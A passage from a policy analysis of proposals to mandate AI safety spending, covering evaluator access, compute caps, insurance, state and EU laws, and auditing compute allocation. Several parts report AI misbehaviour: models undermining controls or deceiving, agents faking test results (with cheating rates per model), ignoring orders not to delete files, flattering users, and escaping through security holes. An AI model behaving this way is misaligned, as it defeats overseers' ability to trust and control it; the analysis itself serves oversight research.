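METR's first major report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to tell readers this, and it listed what it had to leave out.

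Anthropic's reason is plausible, and it shows how competition limits openness even at a company that has invited inspectors in. The report still raised concern about how close companies are to letting AI build its own successors, and prompted some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

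OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success.

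Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

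Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because no one forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an inspector, since it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand and debug training. As with the 20 percent pledge, OpenAI made a clear public promise and delivered a reduced version. This case is milder, and the assessors can explain publicly how the limits affect their work.

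Some critics reject the whole approach. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds similar weaknesses in the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. In his reading, the rules don't cover recent jobs at the company under review or pending job offers from it, and they can't stop an evaluator from being lenient in the hope of being invited back.

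Neither critic shows that METR has softened a finding, and METR's report on Anthropic was unflattering. The point that companies can revoke access is stronger, because an evaluator who depends on an invitation is likely to be most useful when the company has little to hide.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced an accord with Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists as Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the plan as self-regulation. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

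The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, but there is no legal penalty for a company that misses them.

### Limits that rivals might accept together

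Companies have also begun to discuss limiting AI capability. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise only as companies showed that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had already published perplexity data for its own models.

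Anthropic replied within a week. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity score.

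This behaviour fits a stag hunt, and it is the strongest sign so far that premise 2 is overstated. In Gan's model, limits on capability research also reduced risk far more than extra safety spending did. But the two companies haven't agreed on a limit or how to measure one, and other developers would have to join. A company that secretly exceeded the limit could still gain a lead. Kaplan's warning about gaming would apply just as much to a limit set by law.

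### When safety sells

Companies have reason to fix faults that annoy their customers, even without pressure from rivals or regulators. An AI agent that cheats, for example by faking a test result so that a job looks finished, is a bad product as well as a worrying one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which the security company Gray Swan began publishing in December 2026, compares such behaviour across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

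The best results show that a developer can make cheating rare without any legal minimum, at least in these tests, but other developers still release models that cheat more often than not. The rates suggest that voluntary effort produces very uneven results even where customers have a direct interest in the outcome. They don't indicate how much each company spends on safety, since one Google model cheats about eight times as often as another.

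A legal minimum might therefore do most to improve the models at the bottom of the list, if it covered this fault. Public scores could also help without a law, because businesses choosing an agent can now see the difference. But buyers only put pressure on developers over faults they notice and care about. That pressure is much weaker when a risk falls mainly on people who never bought the product, or when a company uses a model only internally.

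## Proposals to require safety investment, and the laws now in force

People who want the law to compel safety investment disagree about what it should require. Some would have companies devote a set share of their research budgets or computing power to safety. Others would pay companies for safety work, make them buy insurance, or set a required level of safety and let companies decide how much to spend to reach it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but none sets a spending level.

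### One third of research budgets

The best-known figure for safety spending comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues circulated in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. They ask large technology companies and public funding bodies to put a third or more of what they spend on AI research and development into a list of research problems and into making sure that people use AI safely and ethically.

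The request doesn't mention a law, though Bengio and his co-authors call for many legal requirements elsewhere in the paper. They want regulators to require incident reports and give outside auditors access to models from the start of development. They also want developers to have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and governments to be ready to license or halt the most capable systems. None of these requirements would set a share of the budget for safety. The most prominent supporters of the one-third figure therefore treated it as something companies and funders should do voluntarily.

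Writing the one-third figure into law would also take some drafting. The research problems include reducing bias and building defences against AI-enabled attacks, so a company could reach one third partly with work that does little to make its own models less dangerous. Bengio and his co-authors also describe the amount as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That is true only if capability research also gets about a third and the rest goes to something else. If everything outside safety is capability research, safety gets half as much as capability research.

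### A quarter of computing power

In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*. They work with the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan borrowed for his race model. One of their options would require developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. Auditors inside the companies would check these percentages, and the government would adjust them as it measured how fast AI was improving. Lifland and colleagues call the plan tentative and say they spent less than a week on it.

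Developers would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. An inspector would then not need to decide whether each experiment was really about safety, because a company that hid capability research there would be giving it to its rivals. Publication also reduces free-riding, since each developer benefits from the others' safety work. But it doesn't ensure that the work is useful, because a company could fill its safety share with easy experiments that it was happy to give away.

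The two minimums add up to 95 percent, which leaves at most 5 percent for training new models and everything else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown in which an unregulated company puts 66 percent of its computing power into capability work and leaves 7 percent of its chips idle. To comply, the company would have to cut its capability work by more than 90 percent. The idle chips alone would break the rule unless they were excluded from the total.

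The proposal is therefore mainly a limit on capability research, with a safety minimum attached. In Gan's race model, a 25 percent safety share alone left most of the danger in place, which suggests that most of the proposal's benefit would come from the limit.

Gan's model of a single developer gives less support for reserving so much computing power for customers. He finds that the developer can take all its extra safety compute from customers, use most of it early, and come within 0.91 percentage points of the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research. But the model assumes that the developer has no rivals and that its regulator accepts only limited delay, whereas Lifland and colleagues want the delay.

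By November, two of the co-authors, Larsen and Dean, had moved from a minimum for safety to a maximum for capability research. They suggested capping it at 15 percent of a company's computing power. Any research that makes AI more capable counts towards the cap, even if it also makes AI safer, and the company decides how to use the rest. In their example, which uses a looser cap of about 20 percent, the share of computing power for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for research unrelated to capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent.

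A cap makes relabelling less of a problem, because a company gains nothing by describing customer service as safety research. It can cheat only by passing off capability research as something else. But a cap doesn't guarantee any extra safety work, so the case for it depends on the value of slowing AI development and hardly on premise 4. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to arrange something more durable.

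The think tank IFP prefers a conditional rule that would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff into serving customers or into research that makes further automation safer. This avoids slowing companies that pose little danger, but the rule could take effect too late if nobody can reliably measure when a company crosses the threshold.

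It is unclear whether the US government could impose compute shares now. Lifland and colleagues think it could, with little preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected that no federal statute mentions how companies divide their computing power. An agency might try the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to make factories produce more, not less. The commenter estimated that a new statute and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another commenter replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Four years is plausible in ordinary times but probably too long an estimate after a disaster.

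### A figure from nuclear power

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to derive a percentage from another dangerous industry. By ptd's account, safety takes up at least 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of many nuclear plants. The midpoint is 25 percent, so AI companies should put 25 percent of their computing power into safety once AI becomes about as dangerous as nuclear power.

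To find that point, ptd uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score. The post estimates the damage from the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. If danger doubles with every 5 points, Chernobyl is about seven or eight doublings above the hack, or 34 to 39 points. Adding those points to 169, the score of the strongest public model at the time, puts the trigger between 203 and 208.

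Both halves of this argument are weak. ptd calls the danger estimate heavily simplified and inaccurate. The 5-point step is based on the length of tasks AI can complete, but nothing shows that damage grows at the same rate. The argument also compares the worst hack of one year with the worst accident in the history of nuclear power.

The nuclear comparison behind the 25 percent figure has a different problem. Capital spending on plant safety pays for containment walls and backup cooling, whose purpose engineers understand, while much of AI safety compute would go to research that may find nothing. Regulators also set rules about what a plant must withstand, and the 25 percent resulted from meeting those rules rather than from a required level of spending. The analogy therefore supports an outcome standard better than a spending mandate.

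The requirement would also take effect late. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, AI outperforms top human experts at about 210 points, only 5 points above ptd's trigger, and the required share would rise from there. In Gan's model, early safety work was worth the most. ptd concedes that 25 percent at that stage is far too little, but argues that companies might accept it and that it could set a precedent for stronger rules.

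### Paying for safety work or taxing developers

In *AI Security Tax Incentive*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the campaign group that Carson runs, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a publicly available risk management policy. The credit would expire after ten years.

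Suppose a company raises its qualifying spending from $100 million to $140 million. A credit on the increase alone would be worth $10 million, and a credit on the whole amount would be worth $35 million. ARI's two-page outline does not specify which applies. A credit on the whole amount could be very poor value, because a company that went from $100 million to $101 million would collect about $25 million for $1 million of additional work. Under either version, a company that held its spending at $140 million the next year would get nothing, so the credit does little to sustain a high level of spending.

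A tax credit is easier to pass than a mandate because companies welcome the money, and it can't drive a developer out of the market. But the company still pays three quarters of the cost, so the credit changes its decision only about research worth at least that much to it. Research that mostly protects outsiders, where the shortfall should be largest if premise 2 is right, may be worth far less to the company. Like a mandate, the credit also needs a definition of safety research, and ARI's eight categories include data privacy and collaboration between people and AI.

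A safety levy avoids some of this trouble. A company can't relabel money it has already handed over, and a tax office can count chips or revenue more easily than safety research. The chip tax that Jones has suggested is one example. A levy suits research that rivals could copy, since no single developer has much reason to pay for it. However, the outside researchers it funds may lack access to the newest models, while a spending mandate keeps the money with the people who have them.

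A flat levy also gives developers no reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes this criticism of the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. The fund compensates victims and does not pay for research, but a flat chip tax would have the same defect, so it would need to accompany rules about how developers behave.

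### Making developers buy insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants insurers to judge how safe AI developers are. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, begins by criticizing a rival proposal that developers hire licensed private auditors to certify them. These auditors would be tempted to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for a favourable rating.

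If the law required AI developers to carry liability insurance, insurers would inspect them, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover some practices, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger. The government would set the minimum coverage and make sure that insurers could pay, and it could do both without judging AI models. Developers could choose the precautions that reduced their premiums at the lowest cost. A spending mandate gives them no such incentive, because a company can comply even if the money achieves nothing.

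In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout favours compulsory insurance but argues that the details matter a great deal. If the law required only about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, he expects that insurers would compete on price and make little effort to understand the risk, and that the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. He would instead require only the most advanced developers to carry perhaps $2 billion of cover against a few named catastrophes, and would ban self-insurance through subsidiaries.

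Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. But he expects the ordinary market to stop offering cover somewhere above $500 million, so developers would need to form a jointly owned insurer or the government would have to push insurers into a pool. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have already begun to exclude AI risks from existing policies.

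A single insurer for the whole industry creates another problem where developers are liable only for negligence. Courts tend to judge negligence by comparing a company with common practice in its industry. Safety research that raised this standard would expose all the insurer's customers to more claims, so the insurer could save money by keeping the standard low. Trout's remedy is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was.

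Insurance is weakest against the dangers that most worry supporters of a mandate. Two billion dollars would cover almost none of the damage from a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic. Weil accepts that an insurer facing a loss far beyond its means has no more at stake than a paid auditor, but he argues that precautions against ordinary harms, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, also make catastrophes less likely. His argument is reasonable for an AI system that escapes through a security hole, but less so for a kind of failure that has never led to a small insurance claim. A spending mandate could address such dangers if someone knew which research to fund.

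### Setting a limit on the risk itself

Lifland and colleagues think the best rule in principle is a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the risk from each developer, and the government might require it to stay below, for example, a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Companies would have a reason to agree on slower but safer methods, and could move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. A spending mandate, by contrast, requires a company to spend the full amount even if it finds a cheap way to prevent a disaster.

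A limit of 1 percent a month is loose. It adds up to a risk of about 11 percent over a year, whereas Jones's baseline was 1 percent over ten years. Assessors would also struggle to tell 1 percent from 3 percent, since nobody has observed the event they are estimating. Lifland and colleagues accept that the judgments would be subjective, which makes the rule more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government than a required share of compute would be. The best argument for a spending mandate is that counting chips is easier than estimating risk, at least until assessors get better.

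### What the laws in force require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Each developer writes its own framework, so a developer that plans to spend little on safety can comply by publishing a modest plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than many safety measures would cost.

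New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

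All of these laws make developers spend money, at least on lawyers, tests and auditors, but none sets an amount or requires a company to disclose its safety budget. California could come closest to changing that without a new law. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies include verified figures for their computing use in their SB 53 frameworks, and that regulators later make such disclosures compulsory. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say they expect how California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

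The European Union's AI Act goes further in regulating developers' conduct. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, more than it would save by skipping a good deal of safety work. But the Act sets no safety budget and no numerical limit on risk.

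The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to a spending rule. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise that the people responsible for managing severe risks will have resources appropriate to the danger, including staff, money and computing power, and that senior management will oversee those resources. A regulator could use this to question a company that gave its safety team too little computing power, as OpenAI reportedly did before the code existed. But the code sets no figure, so the company and the regulator could argue for years about what is appropriate. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

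### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the proposals. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, published an outline in November with Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

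The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a developer's AI improves, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one such input, so the regulator could probably use this clause to impose a cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose. That would limit capability research without setting a minimum for safety. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

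Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to do the checking. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, developers would typically choose and pay these organisations, which is the arrangement Weil objects to.

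Hashim and colleagues mention no spending minimum in any of the bills. The table compares them with the laws already passed.

| Law or bill | Required safety spending | Main duties | Who checks | Who sets the safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents | State | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Publish a framework, report incidents | State | Developer |
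| Illinois SB 315 | None | Publish a framework, report incidents | State, and independent auditors from 2028 | Developer |
| EU AI Act | None | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | European Commission | Law, in general terms |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | "Appropriate" resources, no figure | Test models and manage risks under a written framework | European Commission, often with outside evaluators | Developer, within the Act |
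| SAFE AI Act (draft) | None mentioned | Pass tests, meet standards, keep within any limits on growth | Government evaluators | Government |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | None mentioned | Get approval before release | Independent organisations | Government |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | None mentioned | Undergo evaluation | Independent organisations | No binding federal standard |

No government in the table has tried to set a minimum for safety spending, so premise 3 remains untested for AI. This may be because legislators think a minimum is unworkable, or because hardly anyone has asked for one.

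### Who wants compulsory safety measures

The second explanation has some support in the lobbying record. In September 2026, ARI and a broad coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government-set standards, compulsory independent audits, and no override of stronger state laws (ARI, 2026). These groups support compulsion about as strongly as any in Washington, but they did not mention a minimum budget.

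Other Senate proposals that month included John Kennedy's planned bill on an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that none had a timetable for a vote.

AI companies now support some regulation, but mostly of the kind that already exists. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* asks Congress to turn the shared elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national system. That would bind rivals as well as OpenAI, which fits premise 2. It would also add little burden for OpenAI, which already has to comply with those laws.

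Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill could make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now. Other safety advocates made similar complaints, and Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). This is a reason not to assume that a company that supports regulation also supports any particular level of strictness.

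When Bengio and his co-authors first published their call in 2023, Insurance Journal reported that some companies feared high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the co-authors, called the claim that regulation stifles innovation ridiculous and said there were more rules for sandwich shops than for AI companies. His reply doesn't address the stronger objection that a fixed cost burdens a small developer more than it burdens Google. A spending requirement set as a percentage avoids this problem better than a flat sum does, and the revenue thresholds in state laws remove it for the smallest companies.

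*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Majorities in every political party and age group said it was too fast. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project came closer to the question of legal requirements. It found that 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

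Neither poll included a question about whether the law should set a safety budget, or what people would give up for one. Support for a rule in general often shrinks once a survey question mentions the trade-offs. These results therefore show that the public could be receptive to a mandate, but not that voters prefer it to testing or licensing.

Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Seventy percent thought the field should give safety research a higher priority than it did, up from 49 percent in a similar survey in 2016. The question was about priority across the whole field, which a law could raise, but so could a university grant or a company's own decision.

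## Whether safety spending can be defined and checked

A law that sets a minimum for safety spending has to define safety spending, and inspectors have to apply that definition to work that developers understand far better than they do. Premise 3 depends on inspectors being able to do this, because a developer that can call anything safety research can meet the minimum without changing what it does.

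### Work that makes AI both safer and more capable

An AI agent that ignores an order not to delete files is dangerous, so training it to follow instructions makes it safer. This training also makes it a better product, and developers would do most of it without any law.

Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, similarly has two uses. It might reveal that a model is deceiving its users, or show engineers why a training run is going badly.

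Good security stops people from stealing a model and removing its safeguards. It also protects a company's most valuable trade secret, so a company would pay for much of it even without a legal requirement.

Misuse filters are AI systems that check whether customers are asking for things like help with weapons. They don't make the underlying model more capable, so they are easier to classify. But they use more computing power as sales grow, and a legislature would have to decide whether to count that as safety spending. In an example by Larsen and Dean, an unregulated company uses 4 percent of its computing power on these filters and another 4 percent on research that does little for capabilities. It could report a safety share of 4 or 8 percent, depending on whether filters count.

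Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix safety and capability work. They think a regulator would find it very difficult to separate the two, partly because companies have better information and partly because the distinction itself is unclear.

### Safety tests that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much safety tests overlap with capability tests. They combined 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings match exactly, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

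| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that an AI judge, standing in for people, prefers | 79% |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards (three types of attack) | −28% to −43% |
| Not flattering users | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

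Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the safety tests at the top of the table measure little that a capability test wouldn't. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they examined were closely correlated with capability. A developer could improve its results on those tests by training a bigger model and then describe the cost as safety spending. The tests at the bottom cover problems that were worse in more capable models, so they better indicate where a mandate could add something.

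Those models are now old, and newer work suggests that the overlap depends partly on scoring. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used R-Judge, a test in which models read records of AI agents' actions and say whether they were unsafe. Scores covering both safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, but the correlation was only 0.16 when the score measured just how often models recognised harmless records as harmless. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily AI agents turn to dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and general capability.

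A regulator could therefore choose tests that separate safety from general capability, and Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how closely each new safety test correlates with capability. But companies don't always use tests as their designers intended. Ren and colleagues criticised developers for reporting a question-answering part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as evidence of safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on BBQ still correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

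### Auditing how a company uses its chips

Inspectors may do better by measuring computing power than by judging research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that only a few companies can make AI chips, that large collections of them are hard to hide, and that their computing power is easy to measure. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists both the amount of computing power and how it is allocated as things inspectors can verify now or soon. Allocation is harder to verify because inspectors have to find out what each computing job was for.

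*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and let outside auditors check the figures. Larsen and Dean have worked out a procedure in which a company first logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what type of chip and for how long. For research jobs, the company also records the code, the data and any AI agent that started the job. It keeps transcripts of customer requests unless the customer has an agreement that it won't, so auditors have no transcripts to check for those customers.

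The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit. Suppose it has 100 old chips and 100 new ones that are three times as fast. If it uses the old chips only for safety work and the new ones only for other work, it can truthfully say that half its chips are used for safety. But the old chips supply only 100 of its 400 units of computing power, or 25 percent.

Next, staff and AI systems sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts would apply consistently and that companies couldn't escape by redescribing their work. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet both conditions, but would leave the company no room to move chips into safety. Westover and Sheffield don't think a perfect boundary is possible,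 so they would rather count too much as capability work than too little.

That preference suits a cap on capability research, its intended purpose. A spending minimum with the same definition would exclude a lot of real safety work because that work also has commercial uses. Developers might then drop such work for less useful research that qualifies.

The company also estimates how much capacity is idle because of breakdowns, spare machines or new equipment that isn't running yet. Auditors need to check this estimate too, since a company could hide a job by reporting the chips that ran it as idle.

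Larsen and Dean suggest that the company publish the results every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had reported as outside the capability category, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 10 percent of the computing power reported as outside that category went to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2 percent did, the chance would be 45 percent for one sample and 95 percent across five successive samples. This works only if the descriptions are honest enough for readers to recognise mislabelled projects.

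Finally, outside auditors check the report. Lifland gives them two tasks: to confirm that the computing power they can see is used as the company claims, and that there isn't any they can't see. A company could pass the first check and still run capability research on chips it rents elsewhere.

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic procedure would withstand serious attempts to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure, though they are not very confident in any one detail of the proposal. If the figure means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that reported a 25 percent safety share might actually have spent only 19 percent. An error of that size is tolerable for a large mandate, but it is bigger than the entire research share in their own example.

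Larsen and Dean worry most that companies will evade the requirement by using outside computing power and by classifying capability work as safety work. Both can happen without an outright lie, because people who need to reach a target tend to decide doubtful cases in their own favour. A company could also have another firm generate training data for it, so Lifland and colleagues would ban purchases of AI-generated data. Larsen and Dean don't rule out deception by executives, or conspiracies that executives don't know about. They still expect compulsory reports to make companies check themselves more carefully, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

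Some of the technology for stronger checks doesn't exist yet. IFP recommends that the US government and industry form a consortium to develop it, with test sites, prizes and a data centre designed to be fully verifiable. Lifland and colleagues think auditors with extensive access inside companies would be enough to enforce domestic rules in the meantime. METR's access to Anthropic suggests that a company can accommodate such auditors, but METR was invited and wasn't enforcing a quota.

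### Publishing the work instead of judging it

Lifland and colleagues would avoid most of these judgments by making companies publish their safety work, so that rivals could read any capability research hidden in it. But publication makes some safety research less useful, because researchers learn most about a company's newest models by experimenting with the code behind them, and the company won't allow that if rivals could then read the code. Lifland and colleagues would exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exemptions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure any capability progress was published. They would still have to recognise capability progress, so the proposal reduces the definition problem but doesn't solve it.

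The threat of publication also works only on a company that minds sharing. A company might be happy to share an advance that rivals were about to make anyway, and publication would then spread it to everyone, including developers in other countries. Lifland and colleagues assume that spending 25 percent of computing power on safety would still advance capabilities as much as spending an extra 5 percent on capability research. Their plan leaves only 5 percent for capability research, so these side effects would effectively double it.

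They would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. They would raise it to perhaps 25 percent once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress. They also consider a confidential version, in which auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets, but auditors would again have to make the judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

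### How relabelling shrinks a mandate

Suppose a developer spends 4 percent of its computing power on safety and a new law requires 25 percent. The developer also spends 8 percent on misuse filters and instruction training, which it has never counted as safety work, but the law is vague enough to let it count them now. It then needs only 13 percentage points of new safety work instead of 21. It reports 25 percent to the regulator, but its real safety share has risen only from 4 to 17 percent.

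Relabelling is cheaper than new research, so the developer will do it first. The table shows what happens at other minimums.

| Legal minimum | Increase on paper | Relabelled work | Real increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 points | 6 points | 0 |
| 12% | 8 points | 8 points | 0 |
| 15% | 11 points | 8 points | 3 points |
| 25% | 21 points | 8 points | 13 points |

A modest minimum could therefore achieve nothing, even though the reported safety share would double or triple. This is a problem for the cautious approach of starting low and raising the minimum later, unless a publication rule or a strict definition limits relabelling from the start.

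The increase caused by the law may be smaller still. If the developer had already planned to raise its real safety share from 4 to 7 percent, the law would be responsible for only 10 of the 13 points. A regulator can't observe what a company would have done without the law, and the company has no reason to disclose its earlier plans.

An audited baseline would help address relabelling. If the regulator used the same definition to measure the developer's safety share before the law took effect, the baseline would be 12 percent, because filters and instruction training would count from the beginning. Requiring a 21-point increase from there would produce 21 points of new work. However, companies would see the law coming and could postpone safety work to keep their baselines low.

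Ren and colleagues describe several ways capability research already passes for safety research, even without a quota. People tend to accept whatever a safety team produces as safety work, researchers adjust their descriptions to win grants, and companies report flattering results to look responsible. Ren and colleagues think companies do this most when the public or regulators are pressuring them, and a mandate would add to that pressure.

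### Whether the research is any good

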